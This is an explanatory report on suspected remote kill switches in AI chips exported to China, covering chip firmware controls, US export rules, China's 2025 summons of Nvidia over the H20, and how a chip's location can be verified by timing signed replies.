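# Suspected remote kill switches in exported AI chips and their use as leverage over a rival

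## What a chip's seller can still control after the sale

AI chips are the processors that train and run AI models in data centres. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading ones, and since 2022 the US government has limited which of them can be exported to China. Chinese officials worry that the chips that do arrive contain a kill switch, meaning any function that lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that one model, the H20, had a kill switch, and Nvidia denied that it did, as Tang reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (2025).

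Whether or not the H20 contains a kill switch, buyers of AI chips, unlike buyers of steel, still depend on the seller after the sale. The chips run on software that the seller writes, and when they break, the spare parts come from abroad. Software and spare parts give the seller, or the seller's government, different amounts of power over the buyer.

### What keeps an AI chip working

An AI chip does an enormous number of simple calculations at once, which suits the arithmetic inside AI models better than an ordinary processor's way of doing a few things at a time, very fast. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip that Nvidia first sold for video games. They contain billions of transistors and need a special, scarce kind of memory, and only a few companies can manufacture them, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).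 Nvidia designs its chips, but contract factories make them, chiefly those of TSMC in Taiwan. Other companies then build the finished chips into servers, so at least three firms handle a chip before the buyer does.

Training a large model requires many chips. Operators put several chips, often eight, into one server and connect hundreds or thousands of servers with fast network cables to form a cluster. During training, each chip works on its share of the calculation and then exchanges results with the others before the next step begins, so one failed or slow chip can hold up thousands of others. Operators therefore save their progress at intervals and keep spare machines ready.

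An AI chip depends on several layers of software that someone has to supply and maintain. The lowest is firmware, which is stored on the device, starts it, and controls basics such as clock speed and voltage. Owners of modern AI chips generally cannot replace it with their own. The designer signs each firmware release with a secret key. A part of the chip called the root of trust holds the matching public key, checks the signature at power-up, and blocks any firmware that fails the check. This protects the owner from criminals planting altered firmware. It also gives control over which firmware the chip may run to the designer and to anyone who steals the designer's key or can legally compel its use.

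The root of trust can also use a key unique to the chip to sign a statement of the chip's identity and the firmware it is running, a process called attestation. Someone on another continent can check the signature to confirm that a particular genuine chip is running a particular firmware release, without having to take the owner's word for it.

The designer's signing key controls which firmware a chip may run, but it doesn't give the designer remote access to the chip. The owner's staff normally install the firmware. According to their published specifications, data-centre GPUs have no radio or modem, so anything sent to them has to go through the server and the data centre's network, both of which the owner runs.

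The driver, a program on the server's main processor, sits above the firmware and passes work from the operating system to the chip. Engineers write their AI code in the programming software above that. Nvidia's, called CUDA, dates from 2007, and moving a large body of CUDA code to another company's chips takes a lot of work. Each server also has a management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff switch the machine on and off, read its temperatures and load firmware over the network even while the main processor is down. It usually comes with the server and not from the chip's designer. It is probably the layer most exposed to outsiders, so careful operators keep it on a closed network. Operators also need a supply of replacement modules, cables and power units, because parts are always failing in a cluster of thousands of chips.

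### Five kinds of control

Public debate about kill switches tends to conflate five things someone could do to a chip after the sale: locate it, prevent it from starting, slow it down, destroy it, or stop supporting it. Each requires different people to act and leaves different traces.

Locating a chip does not affect how it works. The designer supplies the tracking tool and the data centre's operator runs it. Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, relies on server telemetry (readings that a machine sends about itself) and on the delay in messages to and from the server, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips in audits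 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. Until then the service had been largely opt-in, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. It covers a little over 100,000 GPUs so far, out of the millions that Nvidia has sold, and Nvidia also carries out checks in person at customers' sites. The owner knows about all of this because it installs the software and lets Nvidia in for the checks. A covert tracker would have to send messages through the owner's network, where the owner might see them.

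Stopping a chip from starting requires its designer's involvement. The root of trust already blocks unsigned firmware, and the designer could also write firmware that won't finish loading without a fresh signed permit, or that halts when the permit expires. A server maker could use a cruder method, having the management controller withhold power. The factory would be involved only if this kind of lock needed new circuits, and a government would have to order or persuade one of the companies to act. Unless the seller disclosed the lock, the owner might not learn of it until the chips failed to start. The chips would still be intact, and whoever issued the permits could get them running again.

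The designer could slow a chip by much the same route, since firmware and driver set its clock speed and power limits. An owner who runs standard speed tests on delivery would notice a chip working at half its rated speed, but could mistake an intermittent loss of a few per cent for the effect of a hot room or a bad cable. In a cluster where every chip waits for the slowest, a few such chips would slow the whole training run. The weaker models that Nvidia designs for export are different because Nvidia fixes and publishes their limits before the sale, and nobody has to do anything afterwards.

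In principle, a seller could destroy a chip with firmware that overrides its voltage and heat limits or erases the code it needs to start. A hardware trojan, a malicious change to the circuits themselves, could also destroy it, but someone at the designer or the factory would have to plant the trojan, possibly years before anyone knew whether they would want to use it. A server maker could do damage through the power and cooling controls. A government without a willing company could try to have its intelligence services tamper with equipment in transit. The owner would notice the loss at once but might take far longer to establish the cause, especially if the chips failed a few at a time.

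A seller can stop supporting a chip without having built anything into it. The designer stops issuing driver updates and security fixes, the server maker stops honouring warranties, and spare parts stop arriving. Installed chips keep working, but the cluster shrinks as parts fail, and new programming software stops working with the old drivers. The seller can hardly keep this secret, because the owner finds out the first time it asks for a replacement.

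A government can do this with a legal order, and the United States has most of the legal powers it would need. US export law forbids anyone to service an item they know was exported illegally. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips also covers chips bound for the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. It added that the guidance does not require legitimate data centre operators to stop using or servicing the chips they have. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that assurance holds only "until further notice", so BIS can withdraw it.

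### US export rules towards China since 2022

Washington has so far relied on licences, which bind the people who ship chips, rather than on any function inside the chips. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first broad controls on advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. It revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits. The Trump administration blocked it anyway in April 2025, then let sales resume in July, about two weeks before the Chinese summons. Members of both parties in Congress objected to the reversal. According to Tang, a group of Democratic senators wrote that chips like the H20 would give China capabilities that its own chips could not.

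A larger opening came in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The formal change took effect on 15 January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials who had presumed that they would refuse a licence for such chips now decide case by case. Two ceilings mark out the class:

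- total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, a score that multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation
- total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second

The exporter must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States, and that the recipient will screen its remote users. An independent American laboratory must also test at least a sample of the chips in every shipment.

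Two of these details matter to a buyer who already suspects a kill switch. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, so to qualify, a chip made in Taiwan has to pass through American territory on its way to China. The laboratory confirms that the chips match the exporter's description, above all in performance. That test is meant to catch chips that are too fast and would be a poor way to find a hidden function.

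In July 2026 the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Deliveries to the Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, according to James in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). In its third quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. By mid-November it had stopped shipping them, although it still had US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

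Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also legally rent Nvidia's best chips by the hour in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, as Stanciuc explained in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (2026). The remote access rule, in force since 19 November, is meant to end that. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule aims to align the limits on remote use with those on physical shipment.

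According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone in the world who ships or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. Significant means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. Roughly 570 chips at the top of the H200 class would reach that figure, which is a small cluster by current standards. Data centres that pool their work over a network count as one. The requirement also applies when chips already abroad change to such a use, even if their present holder had no part in the original sale. The rule is therefore a form of control after the sale, though it works through the law and the operator rather than the chip itself.

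The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers that have American headquarters or an American parent company. It also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

As of early December 2026, the remote access rule is in force but may still change. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's lawyers think some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments are contestable, and Nvidia supports a law that would give it explicit statutory authority. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures. Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect and left the dispute over AI chips unresolved, as Ng reported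 in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Formally, an American exporter can still apply to send H200-class chips to China itself.

Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". Their installed chips would keep running, but the operators could find it much harder to buy more.

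## China's summons of Nvidia and the evidence behind it

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia's representatives and posted a short statement about the H20 chip on its website. The complaint concerned a suspected hidden function, whereas Washington's licences and remote access rules are public. The statement was vaguer than many of the headlines that followed.

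### What the regulator said

The regulator began by writing that Nvidia's computing chips had recently "been exposed for having serious security issues", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). Xinhua, the state news agency, used a weaker verb in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), which said the chips "have been alleged to pose serious security risks". The regulator did not say who had exposed or alleged this, and it did not describe a flaw.

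The regulator went on to say that US lawmakers had called for exported advanced chips to carry "tracking and location" functions, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. The lawmakers were evidently the sponsors of the Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill that would require location checks on exported chips. The regulator did not name the experts. The word "mature" is also ambiguous, because a technology can be mature without being in a particular product.

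The regulator then cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Each has an article that lets officials summon a company once they have discovered a significant risk. These articles are a poor fit for a chip seller. The one in the Cybersecurity Law, for instance, covers network operators, and Nvidia doesn't run the Chinese data centres that use its H20s. The Personal Information Protection Law also lets officials order a company to commission an outside compliance audit, but the regulator didn't announce one.

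Finally, the regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in H20s sold to China and to submit supporting materials. It did not list the documents it wanted or tell anyone to stop buying the chip. Its wording presupposed a risk, but it did not claim that officials had found a backdoor, a hidden way in that the owner neither knows of nor agreed to.

Geopolitechs points out that a summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. The fine for leaving a security defect in a product unrepaired is at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), which is small for a company that was expecting to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s. The greater threat to Nvidia was a formal cybersecurity review, which could bar the chip from government agencies and state-owned enterprises.

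### The unnamed American experts

The regulator appears never to have named its experts. The best clue came ten days later from Yuyuantiantan (often written Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. Its *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025) cited two American sources, a think-tank report and Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who co-sponsored the bill.

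Foster had described his plans in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), published on 5 May. He said the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips. Independent technical experts Reuters interviewed agreed. The regulator wrote something similar about tracking. The article also quotes Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, but only on location. He said tracking would show roughly which country a chip was in.

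Foster was much less sure about shutdown. He thought preventing unlicensed chips from starting would be more complex than locating them, and he still wanted to ask the chip makers, "How would you actually implement this?" Later that month, in a talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025), he described a chip that would check at each start whether it held a valid licence, which the owner might have to renew every six months. He said Nvidia's GPU modules already contain a secure timer that could detect when the licence had expired. But he found Nvidia's public documents unclear on whether a debug mode lets someone bypass the firmware check at start-up, which would defeat the lock. He added that his bill called for a study of such licences and did not require them.

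The think-tank report is a likelier source of the claim about shutdown. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also in Washington, proposed "operating licenses" much like Foster's and said that Nvidia and other leading firms already sold chips with many of the necessary features. Someone who read only that passage could fairly conclude that remote shutdown was mature, but the report later said that current AI chips had only some of the components in its design. It added that commercial security features were not usually built to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, and that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them. CNAS also wrote that its scheme did not require secret monitoring or insecure back doors.

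None of these Americans said Nvidia had put a remote shutdown function in the H20. They said the chips had features that such a function could use, such as a secure timer and a key that identifies the chip. Someone would still have to write firmware that won't run without a permit and install it on the chips.

As the story spread, accounts of it blurred the distinction between what engineers could build and what they had built. In the translation in Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have" these mature technologies. On the day of the summons, the Chinese business outlet Caixin went further. Its *Nvidia Summoned by Beijing Over Security Risks* (2025) reported that the regulator had asserted that the H20 has a backdoor vulnerability because of tracking and shutdown technologies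 "built into the chip". A week later, the security writer Bruce Schneier summed up the affair in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) as an accusation that Nvidia had inserted a backdoor.

Even so, Nvidia signs the firmware, and CNAS had suggested that firmware updates could, in the short term, put an early version of the licence lock on exported chips without new hardware. A Chinese official who read the report had good reason to worry about future firmware updates, whatever they believed about the H20s already installed.

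### What state media added

On 1 August, a commentary titled "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?" appeared under the name of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. It demanded that Nvidia produce "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust* (2025). Asia Business Daily's *Chinese State Media Also Pressures Nvidia to Submit Security Evidence* quotes it as saying that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, "must act on what he has said".

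News outlets around the world took this as a rebuke from the Party's flagship newspaper. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found that the newspaper had never printed it. Meng Fanzhe, an editor on the paper's commentary page, wrote it for the paper's commentary account on the messaging app WeChat, where it ran with a video version. He signed off as "your Party newspaper commentary guy" and did not use the formal title that marks a statement of the leadership's views. The piece was therefore official, but it committed the leadership to much less than a printed commentary would have. In the passages that news agencies quoted, Meng asked for proof without offering any himself.

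Yuyuantiantan described three ways a shutdown might work. The first was an extra circuit in the part of the H20 that manages its power. The circuit would cut the power or make the voltage unstable once the chip reached a set temperature, voltage or running time, such as 500 hours. The second was altered firmware that would check the chip's location or authorisation at startup, and then stop it from running or reduce its performance. The third was a driver update. Customers have to install new drivers to get the latest features of Nvidia's CUDA software, and an update could carry the instruction that activates a backdoor. The account added that a shutdown would do no collateral damage elsewhere, because Nvidia sells the H20 almost only in China.

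Most of this is technically plausible. A timer needs no command, which answers the objection from several of Schneier's readers that a GPU inside a server in a closed Chinese data centre has no obvious way to receive one. But a timer isn't remote, and whoever set it would have to choose the date years ahead. The 500-hour example can't describe real H20s, which would have failed after about three weeks of use. Nvidia had been selling the chip in China since late 2023, and there are no reports of H20s failing en masse in their first month.

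The account did not include a test of an actual H20. It cited a security expert from the Chinese firm Qianxin, who said that a manufacturer could build in a shutdown circuit fairly easily, though at some cost, and that software, alone or combined with hardware, would be more flexible. This was again an opinion about feasibility. The account also called every such function a backdoor, including location checks that the owner would know about. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that supports the Chip Security Act, uses the word only for hidden, undocumented access.

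The account's most suggestive argument concerned Nvidia's motive. CNAS had proposed rewarding chip makers that built in security features, possibly by making it easier to export to lower-risk customers in China. Yuyuantiantan considered this alongside Washington's decision to let the H20 back into China and found "significant concerns", implying that Nvidia might have agreed to a backdoor in exchange for access to the Chinese market. But the H20 was on sale before CNAS published its proposal in January 2024, and no evidence has emerged that the Trump administration asked for a hidden function in return for lifting its ban in July 2025.

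### Nvidia's denial and the Clipper chip

On the day of the summons, Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them, Tang reported. Read strictly, this denial does not cover a timer of the kind Yuyuantiantan later described, which would work without remote access.

David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, closed that gap on 5 August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post the company published in English and Chinese. He wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Much of the post was aimed at Washington, where some policymakers wanted such controls. Reber argued that a built-in switch is a single point of failure because anyone who finds or steals the means to control it can use it against every owner. He noted that the same GPUs are used in medical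 scanners and air traffic systems. He accepted features like a phone's remote wipe because the user controls them and can leave them off.

Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency designed to encrypt telephone calls and the government announced in 1993. Officials would hold a copy of each chip's key to unscramble calls. Researchers found flaws, customers distrusted the chip, and the scheme collapsed within about three years. Reber concluded that backdoors weaken security for everyone and destroy confidence in the product.

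The best-known flaw in the Clipper chip, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out. It showed that the control was easy to evade, not that it let criminals in. Yuyuantiantan drew the opposite lesson from Clipper, claiming that American officials had learned to handle backdoors discreetly. It gave no evidence, but the argument has some logic. Clipper failed partly because everyone knew about it, so a government that still wanted such access would have a reason to keep the next backdoor secret.

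Reber argues well about whether anyone should build a kill switch, but offers much less evidence about whether one exists. Nvidia has a strong commercial reason not to build one, since a single confirmed discovery could drive away customers far beyond China, and this lends its denial some support. But a company that had secretly built a switch, or was under a legal order to keep silent, would issue the same denial. Nvidia could also be sincere and wrong if someone had tampered with the chips at a factory or along the shipping route.

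### What would settle the matter

Reber wrote that product security needs "independent validation", though his post did not point to an outside examination of the H20. Commentary on the website China Diplomacy (2025) called on the United States to submit its exports to independent audits. An audit that both sides could trust would need specialists not chosen by Nvidia alone, access to the firmware's source code and the chip's design, and a way to confirm that the chips in Chinese servers match what the auditors examined. It would also have to cover later updates, because a new release could add a kill switch that the audited one lacked. A clean result would reduce suspicion but not remove it, because nobody can prove that a chip with billions of transistors has no hidden functions.

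A backdoor is much easier to prove once someone has found it, because other people can check the claim on the product itself. In 2025 two security researchers showed that the Chinese company Unitree had sold its Go1 robot dogs with an apparent backdoor that let anyone spy on customers, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). The public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists the flaw, with advice on how to disable it. In August 2026 researchers identified a hidden access mechanism in more than 20 router models from ZBT Link. The routers regularly contacted a server in China and could receive instructions from it, according to DW's *Router's 'backdoor' to China raises cybersecurity concerns* (2026), although there was no public evidence that anyone had used this against customers.

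No one appears to have published anything comparable on the H20. By early December 2026, sixteen months after the summons, English-language reporting contained no technical proof of a kill switch and no formal CAC finding against the chip. The regulator does not seem to have released the materials it demanded or said whether Nvidia's answers satisfied it. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, was sceptical from the start because the announcement had so little detail.

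The most likely explanation for this silence is that Chinese engineers have found nothing. Chinese laboratories have had H20s to take apart since late 2023, and a confirmed American kill switch would be an enormous propaganda success, so Beijing seems to have little reason to keep one secret for long. It might do so to hide what its engineers can detect, though, or they might have missed a carefully hidden function.

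China's one formal finding against Nvidia concerns competition, not kill switches. JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law by failing to keep conditions attached to its purchase of the networking company Mellanox. A different regulator had summoned Nvidia over its chips.

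### The Micron review of 2023

The CAC has gone much further against Micron, an American memory chip maker. On 31 March 2023 it opened a cybersecurity review of the company, citing the security of supply for China's critical information infrastructure, and on 21 May it ruled that Micron had failed. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese companies that officials class as operators of that infrastructure had to drop Micron's products, and many others became wary of them.

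The Micron and Nvidia cases differ considerably in legal terms. The Micron case went through a review system that China set up in 2020. Under that system, an office with members from 13 ministries can propose a review if a product may affect national security, and a central Party commission must approve it. The Nvidia summons required neither step, and no formal review of Nvidia seems to have followed. A summons can also end without further action, as happened after Chinese officials summoned Walmart in March 2025.

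The Micron and H20 cases look more alike in their evidence. The regulator said that Micron's products had serious security problems but did not publish technical details, so outsiders could not check the claim. A formal finding against the H20 would therefore show that officials had decided to restrict the chip, but would not by itself show that it has a kill switch.

The Micron ruling also prompted direct talks between the Chinese government and senior American politicians, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Beijing had seen that a security case against a chip company could get Washington's attention. It may have held back with Nvidia because the company's chips are harder to replace. Chinese buyers could get memory from South Korean manufacturers, but few suppliers could match Nvidia's processors.

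### Why Beijing acted

Security concerns have the most direct support as an explanation for the summons. Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors that their makers could operate by remote signal. Two days after the warning, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which told officials to explore using "new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips. George Chen (2025) reported in *For Nvidia*, a newsletter based on advice to clients of the consultancy The Asia Group, that sources close to the CAC described a concern that the United States might one day disable Nvidia's chips remotely. The regulator, they said, wanted to warn the company off. This account fits the statement, which emphasized American proposals and gave no details of a flaw.

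Fear of a shutdown also fits the advice that Chinese authorities gave companies in the following weeks. According to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), officials discouraged use of the H20 in general, but most strongly for government and national security work, which a state that feared a shutdown would protect first.

Chen put more weight on politics. The summons came days after US-Chinese trade talks in Stockholm and soon after Washington let H20 sales resume, and he read it as a signal to a domestic audience and a reminder that China could refuse to buy. Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics likewise thought that stronger Chinese alternatives let China use Nvidia's hardware as leverage in negotiations, as Notebookcheck reported. The antitrust finding in September, which came just before another round of talks, looks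 like the same tactic, and *China says Nvidia violated antitrust laws as it ratchets up pressure* (Kahn, 2025) presents it that way. This evidence is mostly about timing, and US-Chinese trade talks were so frequent in 2025 that almost any move against Nvidia would have fallen near a round of them.

Support for domestic chips explains some of the criticism of the H20 that security concerns don't. Yuyuantiantan ended its article by complaining that the H20 had only about 20% of the computing power of Nvidia's H100 and fell short of a Chinese energy-efficiency standard. These complaints are reasons to buy a different chip but are unrelated to a kill switch. The security ministry's warning had also recommended Chinese chips for sensitive posts. However, Charlie Chai of 86Research expected the pressure to be mainly symbolic, because most Chinese developers were still deeply invested in CUDA.

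In a television interview in July, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the United States did not sell China even its third-best chips, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, a remark quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* summarises a *Financial Times* report that Chinese leaders found this insulting, and that the CAC and two other agencies stepped up their efforts to steer companies towards Chinese chips. This is good evidence of why officials discouraged purchases, but weaker evidence of why Nvidia was summoned, because the link rests on the same regulator being involved in the same month.

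These motives are compatible, and different officials probably had different ones. Fear of what Washington might require later best explains why the regulator chose this particular complaint. Bargaining and Lutnick's remarks help explain why it came that summer, when the H20 had already been on sale in China for well over a year. If Beijing had believed the chips already contained a working switch, it would presumably have removed them from state-run systems faster. Yet in November 2026 a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese procurement and planning documents found over $3 billion in projects tied to restricted Nvidia processors, according to *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Local government ventures, universities and state-owned engineering groups were among those involved.

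## How an exported chip can be located

China's regulator complained about tracking as well as remote shutdown, and Nvidia openly offers a tracking tool. In the leading method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message over the internet and times the reply. The delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server, and the chip needs no hidden transmitter.

GPS signals often fail to get through the walls of a data centre, and a determined owner could fake them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers outside antennas, but the check would then depend on equipment the owner controls. Brass and Aarne compared the options in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American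 think tank, and found message delay the most promising.

### Timing a signed reply

The server, known as a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number it has never used before. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. The landmark then checks the signature, as in attestation, to confirm which chip answered. Nobody could have prepared the answer in advance, because nobody knew the number. The landmark also records the round-trip time, from sending the challenge to receiving the reply.

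A signal in a fibre-optic cable travels at about 200,000 km a second, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. It has to go out and come back, so:

distance ≤ (signal speed in fibre × round-trip time) / 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so each millisecond (ms) of round-trip time allows another 100 km of distance. If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 10 ms, it can be at most 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km away, perhaps in Malaysia or on Sumatra. It can't be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km from Singapore, because a signal would need at least 26 ms to get there and back through fibre. Radio links can be faster, but even at the speed of light the round trip takes about 17 ms.

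The chip may be anywhere inside a circle around the landmark. A second landmark in Bangkok would give a second circle, and the chip would have to be where the two overlap. Even a large overlap is precise enough for export control if no part of it lies in China.

Real messages take longer than the formula's minimum because cables don't run straight and routers delay traffic. Ider and Laurent (2025), in *GeoFINDR*, looked at delays between internet servers at known locations. A round trip of about 20 ms could mean a distance from 250 to 1,100 km, while the formula would allow up to 2,000 km.

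Engineers can shrink the circle by having the landmarks time messages to one another and using those times to convert delay into distance. A later technical proposal that shares the IAPS paper's title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, would set the maximum distance for each delay so that about 95% of the measured landmark pairs fall within it. The smaller circle is no longer a physical limit, since about one pair in twenty was farther apart than that maximum.

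Under the proposal, the server's main processor has to relay the messages because most AI chips can't run the exchange themselves. The design must prevent that processor from producing signatures of its own. The owner also has to open the firewall, which would normally block messages from landmarks. Each landmark then sends a series of messages, typically 20, and keeps the fastest time. The scheme's operators would flag a chip only if suspicious readings persisted over hours or days.

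Timing a chip's replies to messages can't locate it if its owner refuses to take part. If a Chinese data centre blocks the messages, its H20s never reply, so there is no round-trip time to convert into a distance.

### Late replies and stolen keys

An owner can easily delay a reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes round-trip time as one-sided evidence for this reason. A quick reply shows that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur took 60 ms to answer a landmark in Singapore, the reply would show only that the chip was within 6,000 km of Singapore, an area that includes every large city in China. The owner would not have proved that the chip was outside China, and AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could treat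 such a wide area as a sign of tampering.

Making a chip look nearer is much harder. An unusually direct private line might do it if engineers had calibrated the distance estimate on ordinary internet traffic, but the line could not carry signals faster than the physical limit. Someone who took over a landmark could also falsify its timings. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends placing many landmarks near the countries where diversion is most likely and keeping a central register of where each chip should be.

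The key is probably the weakest point. If someone copied it out of the chip, another machine near the landmark could give prompt, correctly signed answers while the real chip worked in a different country. James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's public documents place the key on the chip's own silicon, where it is very small and difficult to remove. But *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design the security features around the key to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip in a laboratory, and a government that had diverted thousands of chips could afford a laboratory.

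Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by its physical quirks instead. Their program makes the chip's many processing units race to increase a shared counter. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which the units reach the counter, and that order serves as a fingerprint. Each challenge changes the details of the race, so an owner can't reuse an old answer. In a test on 24 rented H200s, the program matched a single new fingerprint to the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better of two attempts, it was right every time.

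Fingerprints may take too long to produce for response times to show reliably where a chip is. Each took about 2.9 seconds, and a variation of just 1% would be 29 ms, more than a signal needs to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. Tee and Happel recognise this problem and say that an owner might also find a way to run the program faster, which would leave time for the signal to travel farther. They have not yet tested whether fingerprints survive transport, ageing or changes in temperature.

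### How accurate the tests have been

Under good conditions, researchers have located machines to within tens of kilometres. Ider and Laurent tested their method on an ordinary computer at a campus 25 km south of Paris, which represented a data-centre machine whose operator lied about its location. Their best estimate was 22.1 km off, and their average error was 22.6 km. These errors are close to the campus's distance from Paris, so the method may have done little more than identify the nearest big city. That is still enough to tell one country from another. Ider and Laurent list earlier methods with average or median errors between 88.5 and 166 km.

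Alpay and Alpay's 2026 tests of rented AI chips show that locating a chip by timing messages depends heavily on having reference points nearby. In one run, they timed messages from a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia to 30 distant reference points. The tightest limit placed the machine within 3,168 km of one of them, which was enough to rule out nine false locations, including Singapore, Tokyo and New York, but not Reykjavik.

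A test of a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices. One probe returned an impossibly fast time, evidently because its registered position was wrong, and was discarded. The others placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre its provider claimed and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest probe got its reply in 0.79 ms, which by the formula puts the machine within 79 km of it. An older V100 chip had fewer landmarks around it and could be located only to within 270 km.

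These figures are for the server's internet connection. The probes timed replies from an open port on the machine, not messages signed by the chip, so the test did not measure signing time. A location scheme would have to count that time as distance or subtract an allowance for it, and a chip that signed faster than the allowance would then look nearer than it was. Avellar and Grunewald mention a successful but "rudimentary" prototype on Nvidia's H100 but give no error figure. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the prototype ran on servers rented from Google.

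Estimates from policy groups fall in the same range. The Center for AI Safety gives about 50 miles (80 km), and the Foundation for American Innovation, which also supports location checks, gives a median of about 60 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts the best case at about 20 miles.

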